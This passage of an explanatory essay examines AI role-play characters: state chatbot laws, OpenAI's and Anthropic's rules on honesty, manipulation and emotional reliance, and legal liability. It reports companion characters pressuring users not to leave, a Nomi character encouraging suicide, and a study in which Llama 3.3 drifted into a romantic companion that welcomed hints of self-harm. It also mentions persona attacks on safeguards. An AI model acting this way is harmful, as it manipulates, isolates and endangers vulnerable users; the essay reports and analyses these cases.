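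California's game exemption creates a different risk, because it may help opponents attack the law. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law is based on content, and so normally faces the strictest review, if it applies to speech because of the topic discussed. The exemption depends on topic, since Ysolde loses it if she can discuss mental health. California could answer that the law regulates what a system does, namely sustain relationships, and requires notices and safety measures without banning any subject. Because the law has a severability clause, a court could also strike out the exemption and keep the rest, which would leave game studios worse off.

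Laws that require notices are easier to defend. Courts let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, and "this is not a human" is such a fact. But the requirement still has to be reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, so evidence that repeated reminders distress lonely users would weaken the state's case.

Age checks also affect adults, who have to prove their age or accept a chatbot designed for children. *Paxton* upheld such checks only for pornography sites. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans are failed ideas carried over from social media, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules. A company may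 well find it easiest to apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, which could leave adults with duller characters even in states that never passed a law.

The federal government may join the opponents. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws on First Amendment and interstate commerce grounds, according to Nelson Mullins, a law firm. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, and its plan for federal legislation would leave states free to protect children. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Hochul in July to veto New York's bill (CCIA (2026)), but she signed it. By early December, no court appeared to have ruled on a challenge to any of the four state laws, and the provisions most vulnerable to legal challenge had not taken effect.

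## What developers require of a model in character

Developers already give their models rules for role-play, whatever happens to those state laws. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model, Claude. Both companies let a model play a murderer or a lover, but hold it to some obligations while it does.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover.

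The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) contains worked examples close to the problems of AI characters. That edition is no longer in force, but in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the same absolute prohibitions and fundamentally the same order of authority.

### Which rules a story can switch off

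That order of authority determines what a story can change. Each rule in the 2025 edition had a level that determined who could override it.

| Rule in the 2025 edition | Level | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid swearing | Guideline | The user, just by asking for a realistic pirate |
| Don't lie | User | The user or the app's developer, but only explicitly |
| Don't give definitive medical advice | Developer | The app's developer, but not the user |
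| Don't undermine the user's human relationships | Root | Nobody |

One of OpenAI's examples on medical advice closely resembles Dr. Vance's case. A user reports getting dizzy on standing up too quickly and asks what is wrong. OpenAI wanted the model to explain the likely causes and when to see a doctor, and counted a definitive diagnosis as a violation. If Dr. Vance had run on an OpenAI model, the company running the app could have removed this rule, but a user could not have done so by asking for a doctor who breaks every rule.

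The character's creator falls between the two. If the app passed a creator's description to the model as the developer's instruction, a teenager's tagline would carry the developer's authority. OpenAI could still argue that "breaks every rule" describes a personality and does not explicitly instruct the model to practise medicine.

### Sincere and performative assertion

The honesty rules in the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution apply only to sincere assertions, which are statements the speaker puts forward as true. A performative assertion is one that both sides understand is not the speaker's own view, such as a line in a role-play the user set up or an argument in a persuasive essay the user requested. Claude isn't lying when it makes a performative assertion, even if the statement is false.

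This resembles Searle's idea of pretended assertion, but it depends on what both sides understand, not only on what the author intends. That makes it easier to apply to a language model, whose intentions are disputed. A user's misunderstanding therefore matters too. If a user stops realising that the love story is a story, the character's declarations are no longer clearly performative, even if the model is producing the same sentences as before.

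OpenAI drew a similar line without using these terms. If a user asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article, the model can supply them, because "it's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth". This test is slightly more lenient toward developers than Anthropic's, because an expectation can be sincere but unreasonable. If a confused user takes a vampire's autobiography literally, that expectation of truth might be unreasonable under OpenAI's test, but the user would still not share the understanding that Anthropic's test requires.

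The distinction applies line by line. When a fictional ship's surgeon says he trained in Lisbon, he is speaking performatively, but his advice about the user's own infected hand raises the same problem as Dr. Vance's advice about the tablets.

It also covers only lying. A character can beg a user not to log off, or threaten to be miserable all night, without saying anything false. Both companies therefore have separate rules on manipulation. Anthropic forbids Claude to manipulate users against their interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions, and a business that builds an app on Claude can't lift this ban. OpenAI's 2025 edition barred the model from using psychological manipulation to pursue its own agenda. That wording is narrower, since a clinging character arguably serves the app's agenda rather than the model's. But a separate commitment in the same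 document ruled out using OpenAI's models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy.

### "Are you human?"

Anthropic requires that Claude never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. An app can give Claude another name and personality, but it can't make the character claim to be a person when a user really wants to know.

OpenAI's 2025 rule against lying appeared weaker because a developer could explicitly override it. In one example, a developer tells the model to be "Fred" and to deflect questions about whether it is based on GPT-4. OpenAI accepted the reply that Fred isn't sure and is "just a bot named Fred". The reply is untrue of the model, but it doesn't present the model as human. In the same edition, OpenAI let the model answer "How are you?" naturally only where this was unlikely to make anyone think it was human. OpenAI also noted that its usage policies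 forbid some kinds of intentional deception. Those policies would have been an obstacle for a developer who wanted another Big sis Billie, but the honesty rule alone might not have stopped the model from complying.

The word "sincerely" is hard to apply. An elf who meets a stranger in a forest may ask whether the stranger is human, and a model that answers by explaining language models has misread the scene. The question may be real if the user drops the character's name, mentions something from daily life, or writes in brackets, as many role-players do when they speak as themselves. Gavalas's question about whether he was in a role-playing experience also suggested sincerity, because no character in a spy story needs to ask it.

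When the signs conflict, a short truthful answer followed by an offer to continue seems best, since it interrupts the player's story for only a few seconds.

"Do you really love me?" is harder to answer, even outside the story. The 2025 edition told models not to confidently claim or deny that they were conscious. It counted a reply in which the model pretended to have feelings as a violation, but it also criticised a reply in which the model denied having any, because it was neither natural nor empathetic. A model could truthfully say that it is an AI and that the declarations of love were part of the story, but it couldn't give a simple yes or no about whether it felt anything.

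### A user who would give up his friends

Suppose a man has spent two months role-playing a love story with Marta, a lighthouse keeper. One evening he adds in brackets that he has told his friends he won't see them any more because he would rather be with her. He may still be writing as his character, a sailor with friends in port, but the brackets suggest that he is speaking for himself.

OpenAI had a very similar example, in which a user feels like giving up on people and wonders whether to stop talking to all his friends. In the approved reply, the model sympathises, warns that this might leave him lonelier, and suggests telling his friends how he feels. In the forbidden reply, it agrees that people let you down and invites him to focus on what he has with it. Because this rule is at the root level, neither the man nor the company behind the app could authorise Marta to welcome his news.

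The example doesn't show whether Marta has to break character, because the model in it is speaking as itself. Marta could stay in the story and send the sailor to the harbour tavern on Friday, on condition that he comes back with gossip. This might work well for a man who is half playing. Plain speech would be better for a man who thinks of Marta as his partner, because in the story he would be meeting his friends as a favour to her.

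In a related example, a user is falling in love with the model. The approved reply is warm and says that the feelings are fine if they don't damage his life or his relationships, while the forbidden one declares a unique connection. A strict reading would prevent Marta from ever returning his love. But the edition forbade "proactive flirtation", which suggests that a romance the user asked for might be allowed, though OpenAI left that to judgment.

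The older example about friends also left open what Marta should do if the man listens politely and still doesn't call his friends. The 2025 rule forbade any relationship that undermines a user's desire for human company, but didn't say when a romance starts to do that. The 2026 edition, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, tells the model to raise consequences that a user may have overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what he would decide as his decision. On that approach, Marta should warn him and then respect his choice. But if the relationship itself is harming him, she contributes to the harm by continuing it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The older example has the same weakness, because the choice between kindness and sabotage is obvious.

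Anthropic's constitution deliberately relies more on judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Claude may give emotional support to someone who depends on it, but should also help that person find support elsewhere. Anthropic wants people to come back to Claude as they would to a friend who is good for them, not out of compulsion. Marta should therefore side with the man's friends. Claude has to work out when she should step out of the story to say so, and whether she should eventually end the romance.

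Character.AI chose a blunter solution for children. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with characters by 25 November, with a daily limit until then, and it later offered them more structured interactive stories. If the company knew his age, a 15-year-old in love with Marta could no longer tell her so in open-ended chat. This avoids having to decide which sentences are sincere, but it doesn't protect adults or children whom the company has recorded as adults. For adults, Character.AI has relied on notices and on rules against content such as the promotion of self-harm. Those rules don't cover a tender scene in which Marta is glad to have the sailor to herself.

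OpenAI also has stricter rules for teenagers but lets them keep chatting. Since December 2025, its rules have required models to refuse "sexualized or violent immersive roleplay" with users aged 13 to 17, according to its *Model Release Notes*. That phrase doesn't clearly cover a chaste lighthouse romance. An August 2026 update added guidance on which "relational interactions" are appropriate for teenagers.

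In February 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that a character on Nomi, a companion app, had encouraged a user to kill himself. The user was testing the chatbot and was not in danger. A representative told him that the company didn't want to censor its AI's "language and thoughts", and the company said it preferred to teach the AI to listen and to care about the user. On this approach Marta's good nature would be the only safeguard. That may be enough on most evenings, but the Nomi character's good nature failed in the reported conversation.

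### Do models keep the rules?

Writing a rule doesn't make a model follow it. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI admits its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released tests that measure how well models follow the Model Spec as a whole (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026).

OpenAI published figures on emotional reliance in October 2025, the same day it added the rule about human relationships. In deliberately difficult conversations, its updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the version released that August. OpenAI also estimated that the model stayed over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. The improvement is large, but OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, and the figures don't measure role-play separately.

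Even a 97% success rate can produce bad replies over a long relationship. If a user mentioned his friends on 30 evenings, and the model had an independent 3% chance of a bad reply each time, the chance of at least one bad reply would be 60%. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A model that has handled Marta well for a month may go on doing so, and one that has begun to treat the man as its husband may reply badly every night.

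Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found evidence of that second pattern. They measured how far the internal activity of three openly available models moved from the state typical of a helpful assistant. Conversations about coding kept the models close to that state, but conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the model's own nature made them drift. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 gradually became a romantic companion and responded with enthusiasm when the user hinted at self-harm. In a separate test of attempts to get around the models' safeguards using personas, preventing the drift roughly halved harmful replies. These models are older and smaller than the best current ones, and a single conversation is only an illustration, but it shows why testing one reply to one message can miss the problem.

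Long conversations also cause a simpler problem. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT may have to drop part of a very long conversation, and that the user may not know which parts remain. If it drops the message that set up the story, it has to infer from the rest that Marta is a character. It may also lose the bracketed message about the man's friends, the one thing he said as himself.

Companion apps do worse on at least one simple point, which is how characters respond to a goodbye. The 2025 edition required a model to return a user's goodbye and treated even asking whether the user needed anything else as a violation. In a study by De Freitas and colleagues, characters on apps including Character.AI and Replika sometimes pressed simulated users to stay. Those companies had never promised to follow OpenAI's rule, which OpenAI wrote partly as a matter of style, but the comparison suggests that the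 rule forbids something characters actually do.

### The case for uninterrupted fiction

Readers of a ghost story don't want the author to confirm on every page that ghosts aren't real. Interruptions like this do more harm in role-play than in a novel, because the user is also performing and has to get back into the mood. Some of the most valuable scenes are also the darkest. For example, a woman might rehearse confronting her abusive father by talking to a character based on him. If the model broke character to offer a crisis line whenever he became cruel, the rehearsal would be useless.

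Users may also find interruptions condescending, so OpenAI told models to avoid excessive reminders that they are AIs. Adults are entitled to enjoy sad or morbid stories without repeatedly having to prove that they are well. Users also learn to skip a message that appears too often, so they may ignore it when it matters.

OpenAI's examples on suicide support part of this argument. If a user says that he might kill himself, the approved reply acknowledges his pain and gives him ways to get help. OpenAI counts it as a violation to change the subject, or to begin by saying the model isn't a therapist and then supply a phone number. A character that suddenly switched to a stock message would make both mistakes.

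These are good arguments against interrupting often, but the rules on friends and on sincere questions don't require that, because they apply only when something in the user's own life enters the conversation. Someone could play for a year without triggering them, and the woman rehearsing with her father could tell the model beforehand what she was doing. The model should give her instruction a lot of weight until she says something that doesn't fit the rehearsal. Even then, it can often stay in the role and change what the character wants, as when Marta sends the sailor to the tavern, and speak plainly only when the user may no longer be able to tell fiction from reality.

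A model will still occasionally mistake a well-written suicide note in a tragedy for a real one. This will annoy some players, and good writers are more likely to cause the mistake. The model could reduce the annoyance by asking one brief question in brackets and accepting a convincing answer. After the Raine case, though, developers have reason to be cautious about how easily a model accepts an answer.

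### Why a published rule is not a legal duty

A family can't sue a company merely for breaking its own rules when they are rules like the Spec, which OpenAI wrote and can change at any time. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance in October. American courts generally let a jury hear that a company broke its own safety policy, but the law still determines how careful the company had to be, because otherwise a company that set itself a demanding standard would be worse off than one that wrote nothing down.

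A rule may still be useful evidence of what a company foresaw. OpenAI says its 2025 rule on human relationships discourages language that could contribute to "isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant", even if someone sees the assistant as a companion. After publishing that, OpenAI would find it hard to convince a jury that no one could have foreseen a user giving up his friends for a chatbot. The approved replies could also help a family show that a safer response was feasible.

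OpenAI added the rule on 27 October 2025, six months after Adam Raine's death, so it is only weak evidence of what the company foresaw while he was alive. American courts usually don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making improvements. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this restriction doesn't apply to strict product liability. The Raines might therefore be able to use OpenAI's new rule to support their claim that ChatGPT was defective, but not to prove that OpenAI was negligent.

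A rule is weaker evidence against a company that didn't write it. Google didn't write the Model Spec, and the rule on relationships appeared 25 days after Jonathan Gavalas died. A lawyer could still cite such documents to show what developers had begun to worry about, and expert witnesses could use them to explain what a careful developer does.

A published rule can also become a promise to customers. If a company advertised that its characters never claim to be human, but they regularly did, a state could treat the advertisement as a deceptive practice without proving that anyone was hurt. OpenAI has admitted that its models don't fully follow the Spec, which gives it some protection against such a claim but also makes it difficult to answer a lawsuit just by pointing to the rule.
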